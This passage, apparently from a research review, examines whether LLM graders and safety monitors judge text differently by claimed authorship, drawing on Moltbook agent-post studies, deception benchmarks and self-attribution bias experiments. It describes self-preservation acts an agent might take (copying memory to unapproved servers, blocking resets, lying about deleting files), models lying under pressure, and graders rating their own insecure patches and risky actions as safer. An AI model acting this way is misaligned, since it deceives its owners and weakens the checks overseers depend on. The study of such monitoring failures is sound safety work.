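The stated distrust has also mostly disappeared since the mid-2024 results above. When Bo and colleagues repeated the survey in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five showed no significant average gap in trust between the algorithm and the expert, and GPT-5 trusted the algorithm slightly more. All six rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would predict. In the betting test, the newer models were much better at finding the stronger predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms fell just short of statistical significance. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable public writing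 about AI may both have contributed. If public writing did contribute, any association graders have learned between AI and danger could also change between model generations.

Trust in these experiments mostly meant trust in an algorithm's competence. Nobody asked the models whether the algorithm would deceive anyone, and their answers could differ, since the machine in a takeover story is dangerous because it is so capable. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) has a similar limitation. It found that models favour AI as a subject. Changing only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a closely matched AI one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. A grader can think highly of careers in AI and still expect an AI agent to scheme. These results do make it hard to argue that models have a general hostility to AI that would make them suspicious of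 it.

### How people judge the same act

Training text also includes people's judgments of machines, so experiments on people give a rough idea of the attitudes a model might learn. In the two sets of experiments below, people judged the human more harshly than the AI.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories about hacking bank accounts. In one story a person told an AI to hack the accounts, and in another an AI told a person to do it. In a second pair, with the same two arrangements, the instruction was only to make money, and whoever received it chose to do so by hacking. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

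*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) described an office assistant who installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. In a neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software. One study left the assistant unnamed, and another named it "Ezal". Some participants read that the assistant was human and others that it was an AI. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law against the orders of an authority. This comes close to a label swap on a safety trait, with people as the graders.

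| Act | Rating | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked accounts as instructed | Blame, 0–100 | 47 | 87 |
| Chose hacking when told to make money | Blame, 0–100 | 74 | 94 |
| Unnamed assistant, malicious software | Likely wrongdoing, 1–7 | 4.53 | 5.30 |
| Unnamed assistant, ordinary software | Likely wrongdoing, 1–7 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| "Ezal", malicious software | Likely wrongdoing, 1–7 | 5.17 | 5.58 |
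| "Ezal", ordinary software | Likely wrongdoing, 1–7 | 2.38 | 2.70 |

The human got the worse average in every row, although the difference is negligible for the unnamed assistant with ordinary software. Manoli and colleagues write that participants judged the unnamed chatbot more harshly than the unnamed human, but the averages they report show the reverse. In the bank stories, the AI may have received less blame because participants saw it as carrying out orders. Those stories also don't isolate the effect of replacing a human with an AI, since the party giving the instruction changed along with the party following it.

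Carro and Lagnado also tested a classic AI-risk trope, the AI that seeks power. In one story, the AI decided on its own that money would increase its influence over society, and hacked the accounts to get it. It received an average blame score of 73, not measurably different from the 74 for an AI that had only been told to make money and chose to hack.

Manoli and colleagues found a "double standard" in how people generalise from one bad act. After reading about Ezal the malicious AI, participants rated AIs in general as likelier to do wrong (3.61, compared with 2.51 after the neutral story). Reading about Ezal the malicious human hardly changed ratings of humans in general (4.15 compared with 4.05). Of the human results, this one best supports the four-step argument, because a model that generalised in the same way would come to expect wrongdoing from AIs in general after reading stories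 about a few. But even after the malicious AI story, participants rated AIs as less likely to do wrong than humans.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Manoli and colleagues had mixed results. For example, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, but were less outraged when algorithms discriminated than when people did. A model trained on human opinion could therefore learn to judge AI either more harshly or more leniently than it judges people.

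### What happens when a rubric names a risk

A rubric on self-preservation gives a grader reason to consider whether the author wants to survive, which a rubric on prose quality does not. Its wording also appears in stories about AI. The last step of the argument works only if that wording reminds the grader of more than the rubric's own definition.

The word "unsafe" does seem to work this way. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort user requests into safe and unsafe according to a written policy. The graders were about as accurate without the policy, presumably because it matched what they had already learned. The researchers then changed the policy. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive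 subject unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. On a set of requests in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the new policies, but the graders changed only about 5%.

The graders changed more than twice as many verdicts when the policies stayed the same but the categories were renamed "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, though still fewer than the policies required. They had evidently understood the policies well enough, but the word "unsafe" had led them to fall back on their own idea of what it meant. Some graders still did this under a plainly absurd policy that counted only ball sports as unsafe. Most applied that policy correctly, but the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of the verdicts wrong on harmful material unrelated to sport, which the policy counted as safe.

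If graders' ideas of "power-seeking" and "self-preservation" are as fixed as their idea of "unsafe", a careful definition will not be enough to make them follow the rubric. Zhang and colleagues' rubric excludes an agent's stated reason from the rating, but a grader with a strong idea of self-preservation might count it anyway. However, Alloula and colleagues studied harmful content, on which developers train their models heavily, and most of the texts were user requests. The graders' fixed ideas were about what the texts contained, not who wrote them. Nobody has shown that graders' ideas of AI-risk traits are equally fixed, or that those ideas depend on the author.

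In the same study, Alloula and colleagues also gave graders short notes explaining unfamiliar terms in the requests. Notes on slang and events too recent for most of the models to know raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06. Notes on regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because the models already knew them, and irrelevant notes did little harm. The graders changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words. An authorship label is also a kind of note, which suggests by analogy that it should matter most where the text alone doesn't settle the verdict.

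A simpler version of the last step would be that graders tend to find whatever the rubric names. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) tested 14 graders with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent grader answers yes to one and no to the other. All 14 sometimes contradicted themselves, from about 6% of pairs for GPT-5 to 66% for a Llama model with one billion parameters. Most of the Llama models leaned towards yes however the question was worded, while OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards no. An OpenAI grader with that tendency would, if anything, report a named trait too rarely.

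Contradictions at this rate matter a great deal when a trait is rare. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of the toxicity pairs, its best result. At that rate, the verdict on 21 of 1,000 Moltbook posts would depend on the wording of the question. That is three times the seven posts that PropensityLabs' grader flagged for self-preservation.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested the argument directly, by having graders score identical text under human and AI labels for deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It varied what graders read about the fate of the model they were grading. Three graders, two from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, labelled a fixed set of 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they were told in one extra sentence that low scores would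 lead to the model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

The graders mostly became more lenient after reading a sentence about shutting down an AI, though it might be expected to bring the familiar stories to mind and make them warier. The effect was largest on borderline responses, such as one that described which household chemicals react dangerously but gave no safety warning. On one set of these, the share that the graders called unsafe fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the grader and the sentence. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came from the sentence about release to the public, which ought to have made a grader stricter. One of the DeepSeek models writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences.

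Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught the graders to avoid conflict. The odd result for public release also fits the explanation that any extra sentence in the instructions makes these graders less strict. The experiment did not test this with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The graders were also looking for harmful content, and whether a passage about bleach is dangerous has little to do with whether its author wants to survive. The result therefore counts against the idea that any mention of an AI's shutdown makes graders suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would apply a rubric on motives.

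A direct test would be easy to run but hard to design, because the author's identity can change the right answer. "I grew up in Ohio and still miss the winters" may be true if a person wrote it but is false if an AI did, so a grader that flags it as deceptive only when it is labeled AI-written is right. The backup post has the same problem. A person who copies notes to a second server is protecting the notes, while an agent that depends on those notes for its memory may be protecting itself. The test needs texts for which the right answer doesn't depend on the author. One candidate is a message asking for administrator rights on a shared project, since a person or an AI could want those rights either for convenience or to take control.

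The experimenter could then vary both the author label and the rubric, with one rubric naming the trait and the other calling it "class 1" under the same definition. If the four-step argument is right, the AI label should produce more flags than the human label, and the difference should be larger when the rubric names the trait. If the difference is the same under both rubrics, the AI label may still lead graders to flag more texts, but the trait's name is not the reason.

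Tice and colleagues' models could help with the earlier steps, since they are publicly available and differ mainly in what their training text said about AI. If stories about AI cause suspicion in grading, the model trained on filtered text should give grades that differ less between the two labels than those from the model trained on ordinary text. The main obstacle is that models of that size may be too weak to apply a rubric reliably.

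## Studies that label text written by AI agents

Several research teams have labelled large amounts of agent-written text for harmful or threatening content, but nobody has tested how an AI byline changes such verdicts. Many teams used text from Moltbook, a site much like Reddit where agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model access to its owner's computer and wakes it every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

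What we can learn about authorship from these studies depends on whether the grader's input showed where the posts came from, whether the grader also scored human text under the same rubric, and which errors the researchers' checks could detect.

### Two studies with almost the same rubric

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate posts from Moltbook's first five days on a five-level scale from "safe" to "malicious". In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security firm 10a Labs gave a language model almost the same definitions and had it label 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. The model first separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into toxic (open hostility), manipulative (covert pressure) and malicious (harms such as scams and password theft). A post that fitted more than one category got the most severe label.

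| Label | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.44% | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | 6.71% | 12.88% |
| Malicious | 1.43% | 1.48% |
| Any harmful label | 18.58% | 18.28% |

The totals almost match, but the mix is very different, largely because of spam from two accounts. Jiang and colleagues' grader labelled 3,987 posts from the hour starting at 16:00 UTC on 31 January as toxic, which is 86% of all the toxic posts in their data. 10a Labs traced about 6,000 of the site's roughly 7,500 posts in that hour to two accounts, probably run by one person, that repeated two messages. One message ended with "AI Agents United – No more humans". Without that hour, the share of posts with a harmful label in Jiang and colleagues' data falls from 18.6% to 8.8%.

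Jiang and colleagues noticed the spam, but they also compared the agents to a crowd whose members lose their individual judgement in a "frenzy". A simpler explanation is that somebody ran a script. The spam also shows how much one decision by a grader can affect the results. Whether the grader labels "No more humans" as hate speech or a silly slogan, it will probably label thousands of copies the same way, and the researchers will count each one as a separate post.

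Both rubrics reveal that the posts were written by AI. Their definitions of "manipulative" list "anti-human" rhetoric alongside fear appeals and demands for obedience, and "anti-human" rhetoric would be odd to look for in posts by people. 10a Labs also adjusted its prompts for "Moltbook-specific language patterns". Neither team graded human posts with the same rubric, so neither can say whether 18% is high for an online forum.

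Jiang and colleagues began their error check by having two annotators label 100 posts independently. Agreement on topic was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but on toxicity it was only 0.44. The annotators then discussed the difficult cases, rewrote the definitions and labelled the same posts again. Their kappa for toxicity rose to 0.75, and was 0.71 on the remaining posts. People evidently find it much harder to agree on whether an agent's post is harmful than on what it is about. The later agreement shows that the annotators had settled on a convention, which could include a shared suspicion of AI.

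The sample was also too small to test the rarer labels. At the rates the grader found, 381 posts would include about 26 manipulative ones and five malicious ones. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 91.86% is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognised either kind. A grader that called every post safe would have given the right toxicity level about 73% of the time.

10a Labs had experts review about 400 posts alongside the model's labels and revise the prompts where the labels seemed wrong. Most of the disagreement was over "manipulative" posts, and 10a Labs warns that this category "may over-capture content in agent communities". That is a serious weakness, because the category contains 70% of the posts counted as harmful and 10a Labs gives no error rate for it. Reviewers who see the model's label first may also lean towards that label.

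A cybersecurity expert separately reviewed the posts labeled malicious for technical signs of an attack. This review could catch false alarms but not attacks that the model had missed. Assumptions about who wrote a post are also less likely to affect this label, because a command that sends an agent's passwords to a stranger is harmful whoever wrote it. Identifying covert pressure depends much more on interpretation. Jiang and colleagues' example of a manipulative post advertises a crypto token as a religion and promises that "When Skynet rises, holders shall be spared." It could be a recruitment tactic or a joke about the *Terminator* films.

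Their example of a safe post suggests that a familiar theme does not always lead to a harmful label. In it, an agent works through the night while its owner sleeps, and it writes, "This is what autonomy looks like - not waiting for instructions". A suspicious reader could easily have taken that for a bid for independence. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, so it cannot show how often such posts are labeled safe.

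### Counting words and measuring tone

Keyword searches avoid the grader's expectations because a word list gives the same result whoever wrote the text. The researchers who choose the words may still have AI in mind. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for keywords and patterns in categories such as "consciousness and agency" and anti-human rhetoric. The consciousness list matched 12.88% of posts. The anti-human list matched only 0.47%, and much of that was satire, while the pro-human list matched 9.92%.

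Labelling by keyword also produces errors. This method labelled 28.7% of all content as related to safety, but also 74% of what agents posted in a community about sport, probably because "attack" and "defence" are ordinary words in sport. More than half of all posts contained a cryptocurrency keyword, mainly because "molt" is the name of a token as well as part of the site's name. Zhang, Mei and colleagues point out the problem with "molt" and say that their keywords may count too much or too little. They report no comparison with human labels, so errors are noticeable only when the results are this odd. They also did not count keywords in human posts, so the study cannot show whether agents use these words more often than people do.

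*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used small, ready-made classifiers to measure sentiment and emotion in Moltbook posts. These classifiers take no written instructions, so they had no rubric that could suggest who wrote the posts. The study found mostly neutral writing, even though identity and consciousness were among the main themes.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used a similar classifier on about 232,000 posts from the first twelve days and found anger to be the strongest emotion in only 63. 10a Labs' grader labelled 8,453 posts from largely the same period as toxic. An insult can be toxic without sounding angry, and "No more humans" is hostile in content but not especially in tone. Still, the two figures give very different pictures of the site.

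### Comparisons with human text

Brach and colleagues did use human text, but for training rather than grading. To test whether Moltbook posts would harm future models trained on them, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the Moltbook posts and other copies on the same number of Reddit posts, each at three strengths. They then tested the copies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They also asked the copies open-ended questions and had DeepSeek-3.2 score the answers from 1 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit human values and interests.

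| Training data | Strength | TruthfulQA, % correct | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 36.6 | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1 | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2 | 80.0 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7 | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9 | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4 | 86.9 |

Brach and colleagues found that training a model on agent-written posts from Moltbook cut its truthfulness by almost half. Training on Reddit posts lowered it nearly as much, which suggests that agent authorship was not the main cause. The alignment results are less clear. The paper describes a consistent decline after training on Moltbook, but only the medium copy of the model had a large drop in its score, and that score's margin of error was about 15 points.

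DeepSeek scored the trained models' answers without seeing the posts, so the study provides no evidence on whether a grader would flag Moltbook posts more often than Reddit posts. The comparison between the Moltbook and Reddit groups is still fair, because every answer came from a version of the same Qwen model and a general bias against machine-written text would have affected both groups alike. No human checked DeepSeek's scores, and Brach and colleagues list their reliance on a single judge as a limitation.

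*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. It measures sentiment, toxicity and subjectivity in human Reddit threads, simulated conversations between personas, and Moltbook text, and sorts all three into the same four subject areas. This could show whether agents and people write differently about the same subject, such as technology. The study covers tone, so a rubric on motives would need its own human comparison. The match between subjects is also imperfect, even with only four broad areas, because agents on Moltbook write very little about gaming.

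### Topic, role-play and human steering

Posts about identity matter most here and are the hardest to match by subject with human posts. They had the highest "manipulative" share, 38.27%, in *Form Without Function* (2026), which labels Moltbook content with the same five level names as Jiang and colleagues. Agents that write about identity may put more pressure on their readers, for instance to join an invented religion, or the grader may have been reacting to the subject. Human forums offer few comparable posts, because people seldom discuss what it is like to be an AI.

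Some of this writing is about practical problems. When 10a Labs grouped 4,943 much-discussed posts by meaning, the largest group, with 294 posts, was about long-term memory. An agent loses what it has learned when a session ends unless it has saved notes, so agents discuss backups.

PropensityLabs also graded only the most upvoted posts, so the share of power-seeking posts in its sample may be well above the share on Moltbook as a whole. Dramatic posts tend to get more upvotes there. In 10a Labs' data, posts in the group on consciousness and subjective experience averaged 101 upvotes, compared with 27 for posts about memory. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that posts they classed as attacks scored six times as high as other posts. Votes are also easy to fake, and one popular post included working code for casting 50 at once.

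A different problem is that the agent may be role-playing. An agent's owner usually writes a configuration file, called SOUL.md, that sets its personality and beliefs. If the file describes a rebellious robot, the agent will write like one. Readers can then tell from the text that the model follows instructions, but not what it would do without them.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found the same ambiguity in laboratory tests. In one scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but included stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in the situation. In scenarios like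 this one, a message telling the model to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always made it drop the character, but researchers can't send that message to the author of an archived Moltbook post.

An agent that is only playing a villain may still do real damage if it has access to its owner's files, and 10a Labs argues that the attacks it found matter whether an agent or a person is behind them. That is a reason to label the act as harmful, but it doesn't support a claim about what the agent wants.

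Some Moltbook posts may have been written or directed by people. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. It tries to distinguish agents acting alone from those under human direction by when they post. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and less regularly if a person tells it when to post. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence, and the rest were in between. About 46,000 other agents in the data had posted too little to classify.

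A 44-hour shutdown of the site gave the method some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors who returned in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular posters had more attentive owners. Timing can still mislead, though. A script that posts a person's own words every four hours would look autonomous, and an agent on a laptop that its owner keeps closing would look human-directed. The paper found no significant link between an account's timing and simple signs in its text, such as promotional phrases. If that holds for subtler signs too, a grader that sees only the text will struggle to tell which posts a person steered.

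Wrong authorship labels normally make two groups look more alike, because each contains some of the other, but on Moltbook they could make the groups look more different. Suppose that 2% of the posts that agents write unprompted express a wish to survive, and that people looking for attention put such a wish into 10% of the posts they steer. If people steer 30% of all posts, the overall rate is 4.4%. Researchers who label every post "AI-written" would then report more than double the true rate for agents acting alone, even if the grader made no mistakes.

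### A worked example: "I do not want to be reset"

Suppose an agent posts "I do not want to be reset." If a rubric covers only whether a post expresses a wish to avoid a reset, a positive label is correct whoever wrote the post. Using the same label as evidence that the agent is trying to preserve itself is harder to justify. 10a Labs warns against this inference in its own data, where labels reflect the risk in the content "rather than verified intent".

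Smith and colleagues explain why the step is so hard. People usually infer one of someone's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. A dog almost certainly wants food, so its owner can tell from its behaviour where it believes the food is. Nobody can say as confidently what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs change easily with the prompt. In a plain conversation, its only actions are more words. Evidence of what the agent did outside the post is therefore much more useful than the post itself.

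The following would help to justify a self-preservation label:

- After learning of a planned reset, the agent copied its memory to a server that its owner had not approved.
- It delayed, blocked or reversed a reset that its owner had ordered.
- It told its owner that it had deleted its old files, but kept a copy.
- In repeated trials, it took such steps when a reset was coming and did not take them otherwise, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

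The following would not:

- The sentence on its own, however heartfelt it sounds.
- A configuration file that tells the agent to play a character who fears deletion.
- A request from the owner for a post on this theme.
- A practical objection, such as that a reset would lose the owner's half-finished work.
- Nightly backups that the owner set up.
- The fact that an AI wrote the post.

Bayes' rule shows how much these kinds of evidence differ in strength. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of agents would really resist a reset. Sentences like this one are common on the site, so perhaps 30% of those agents would write one, as would 20% of the others. Reading the sentence then raises the probability of resistance from 5% to only about 7%. Unapproved copies of an agent's memory are much rarer. If 40% of the resisting agents would make one and only 1% of the others would, finding a copy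 raises the probability to about 68%. The exact figures would differ in practice, but any sentence that both kinds of agent often write will be weak evidence.

The post fits neither of two published rubrics. It describes none of the acts in PropensityLabs' self-preservation category, and *SurvAIval* counts a protest only when it comes from an agent that has to carry out a decision about itself. A grader that flags the bare sentence under either rubric is adding something the text does not contain. The addition may come from the grader's prior about AI or from a loose reading of the rubric, which would also affect its grading of human authors.

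### When a grader finds more deception than the benchmark

Smith and colleagues also report a case in which a grader at first seems too suspicious. They studied MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Each scenario has one key statement, and MASK labels an answer as a lie if it contradicts that statement. They gave a separate grader, which they call an autorater, the whole transcript, including the model's instructions, and asked it whether the model had lied. Its agreement with MASK was low. When the instructions supplied the relevant facts, the autorater often found lies in transcripts from Google's Gemma 3 27B that MASK had labelled honest.

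In one of these transcripts, an assistant for a church has information that the building has rodents. A visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any. The model confirms that they are, so MASK labels the answer honest. But the model also makes up reassuring details, including that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary and that a professional pest control service is handling them. The autorater rated the answer deceptive. When Smith and colleagues read such transcripts themselves, they frequently agreed with the autorater. At least some of the apparent over-flagging therefore came from a gap in the benchmark, which checks only one statement per scenario.

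The autorater could still be too strict in other cases, but that wouldn't show that authorship affects its grades, because it may flag exaggerations and evasions by anyone. Every transcript came from an AI model, and nobody gave the autorater similar answers from people, so there is no way to tell from the results whether it treats AI models differently.

Suppose a grader flags 40 of 100 transcripts and careful human readers find deception in only 30. If the grader still flags 40 when the same transcripts present the speaker as a person, the ten extra flags come from strictness. If it flags 34, six of the ten come from the AI label. The church transcript would suit this test because its invented details would be just as false coming from a human receptionist.

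## Experiments that present a text as the grader's own

An experimenter can also name the grader as the author. If the grader then rates the same text or action more favourably, it shows self-attribution bias. This matters for safety because AI agents often check their own work. A coding agent may review its own patch (a set of changes to a program) before submitting it, and an assistant may rate the risk of its own actions. An agent that is lenient towards work that appears to be its own would miss problems it would catch in somebody else's.

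Chae and colleagues triggered this bias with a statement about the author, but Khullar and colleagues found it mainly when the conversation's layout implied that the action was the grader's own.

### Choices without a writing style

Chae and colleagues avoided prose because its style can reveal the real author. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model did 30 runs, picking the 20 elements it considered most useful for a single story, and nobody wrote the story. All 300 sets therefore drew on the same sentences, and the graders saw them in shuffled order. The models' choices were still recognisable. A simple classifier, which compared each set with the five most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

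In the blind experiment, the ten models graded every set three times with no author named. They gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average. Some of those sets deserved the higher scores, so Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for each grader's strictness and the general quality of each model's choices. After this adjustment, an average advantage of 0.18 points remained.

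Two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, accounted for nearly all of the apparent self-preference, even though neither scored its own sets much differently from the others (+0.04 and −0.08 points). Both barely distinguished between sets, and on every criterion at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. This probably explains the result, because the statistical model predicts that a grader will give weak sets lower scores, including its own. A grader that gives almost everything a 6 does not do this, so its own weak sets look favoured.

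Without those two graders, the advantage fell to 0.003 points. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten and let the size of the self-preference vary by grader, the average stayed at 0.18, but its range of uncertainty, from −0.08 to 0.44, included zero. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the ten models share a self-preference. Individual graders may still have one, because the results varied widely between them.

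### "Your own" and "another language model"

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues used each grader's blind scores to pair a set that the grader had chosen with a set that another model had chosen. The two scores had to be within 0.25 points of each other overall and within one point on each criterion. They kept the 40 closest pairs per grader. Each grader then rated both sets in a pair under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so each label was true half the time.

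This two-by-two design separates who made a choice from who was credited with it. Sets labelled "your own" averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Sets labelled "another language model" averaged 4.48 when the label was true and 4.50 when it was false. The real author made no measurable difference, but the label changed the score by 0.43 points. The gap was 0.57 for how much the elements depended on one another and 0.53 for originality, but only 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling and 0.29 for coherence. Leaving out the two undiscriminating graders raised the overall gap slightly, to 0.47.

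All ten graders gave higher scores when a text was labelled "your own", but the pattern of scores differed between graders. The table compares each grader's labelled scores with its blind scores.

| Grader | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
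| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for choices presented as "your own" but did not reliably lower them for choices attributed to "another language model". GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for the other model's choices but did not reliably raise them for its own. Averaged over the ten graders, "your own" added 0.15 points and "another language model" subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap was a penalty for other models. Simple distrust of machines can't explain the penalty, because "your own" also implies that a machine made the choice. A third label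 naming a human would have shown whether graders mark down everyone else or only other models.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the grader with the largest gap, is also the one that scored its own choices lowest relative to the others' in the blind experiment. A blind test of favouritism would not have shown how strongly this model reacts to a label.

Chae and colleagues then repeated the labelled experiment with ordinary text, using 90 research proposals that the ten models had written. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the graders, first rewrote all the proposals in a similar style. Labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. The label had no clear effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12. The overall effect was about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story elements.

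Feasibility scores fell, so the label does not simply raise every score. Perhaps the graders saw a trade-off between novelty and feasibility, and thought that newer-looking proposals would be harder to carry out. A safety rubric could contain similar trade-offs, so a "your own" label might not always make a grader more lenient.

### Actions in the grader's own turn

Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and tool use in three layouts. In the baseline, the code or tool use appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" layout, it appeared in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" layout, the model produced and rated it in a single reply.

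The clearest results come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. The models wrote patches and rated how likely each was to be correct. Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and always rating working patches above failing ones gives 1.

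The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. Out of 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, the grader would therefore rank about one, eight and eleven pairs in the wrong order, respectively. The scores of failing patches rose more than those of working patches, so the ratings became less useful to a reviewer trying to tell them apart.

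When the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both assistant layouts. A developer who tested a grader on stored examples from other models would expect 0.99 but get about 0.9 once the grader was checking its own work. However, the paper is inconsistent about which model did the grading. According to its text, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison changes the grader as well as the author.

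Better support comes from experiments in which many models rated one another's patches. Graders gave extra credit to a patch shown in an earlier assistant turn mainly when they had written it themselves. In a discussion of the paper, Khullar and colleagues added that graders in the baseline layout were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others'. On code, then, having written the patch and seeing it in an assistant message each had little effect alone but a large effect together. This also makes it unlikely that the assistant-turn layout biases graders merely by repeating the patch or including the conversation that led to it.

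Models also tended to rate an action as less risky when it was presented as their own. In one setting, a grader was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the layout presented the patch as its own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky when they had just done it themselves. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

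The bias did not appear for every model in every setting. It also did not always require freshly produced work, since ratings shifted in computer-use scenarios that Khullar and colleagues had prepared in advance. Their results for prewritten essays on ethical dilemmas are hard to interpret. They write that models more often became lenient towards essays presented as their own, but their ranking lists three models as more lenient and seven as harsher.

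**When nobody asks for a check.** Layout can matter a great deal even for mistakes that the model did not make. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often 14 open-weight models still reached the right answer. He defines the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's reply ÷ success with the error in the user's message)

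A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models.

The models in this experiment were in the middle of an answer, and nobody had asked them to rate anything. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so most of it seems to come from a tendency to continue without checking. Tsui attributes this tendency to training examples that rarely contain self-corrections. A grader explicitly asked for a rating already has a reason to check, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how lenient it would be. Tsui also limits his claim to the text's role in the conversation, because moving an error into the model's reply changes its position as well as its apparent author.

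Khullar and colleagues suggest starting a new conversation, which should remove the layout cue. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that models reviewed their own work better in a fresh session than when they reviewed it twice in the session that produced it. The two kinds of review also differed in language, so the fresh session may not explain all of the improvement.

### Why statements mattered in one study and hardly in the other

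The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Khullar and colleagues had models rate insecure patches with a statement that the grader had written the patch, a statement that another model had, or no statement. Each grader's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. This difference is small compared with the effect of layout, but it is about 5% of the scale, and Chae and colleagues' labels moved scores by 7% on story elements and 2% on research proposals. A 2% effect could easily be present in Khullar and colleagues' data. Some disagreement remains, because they report that the wording did not reliably produce the bias, which suggests that the small differences had no consistent direction.

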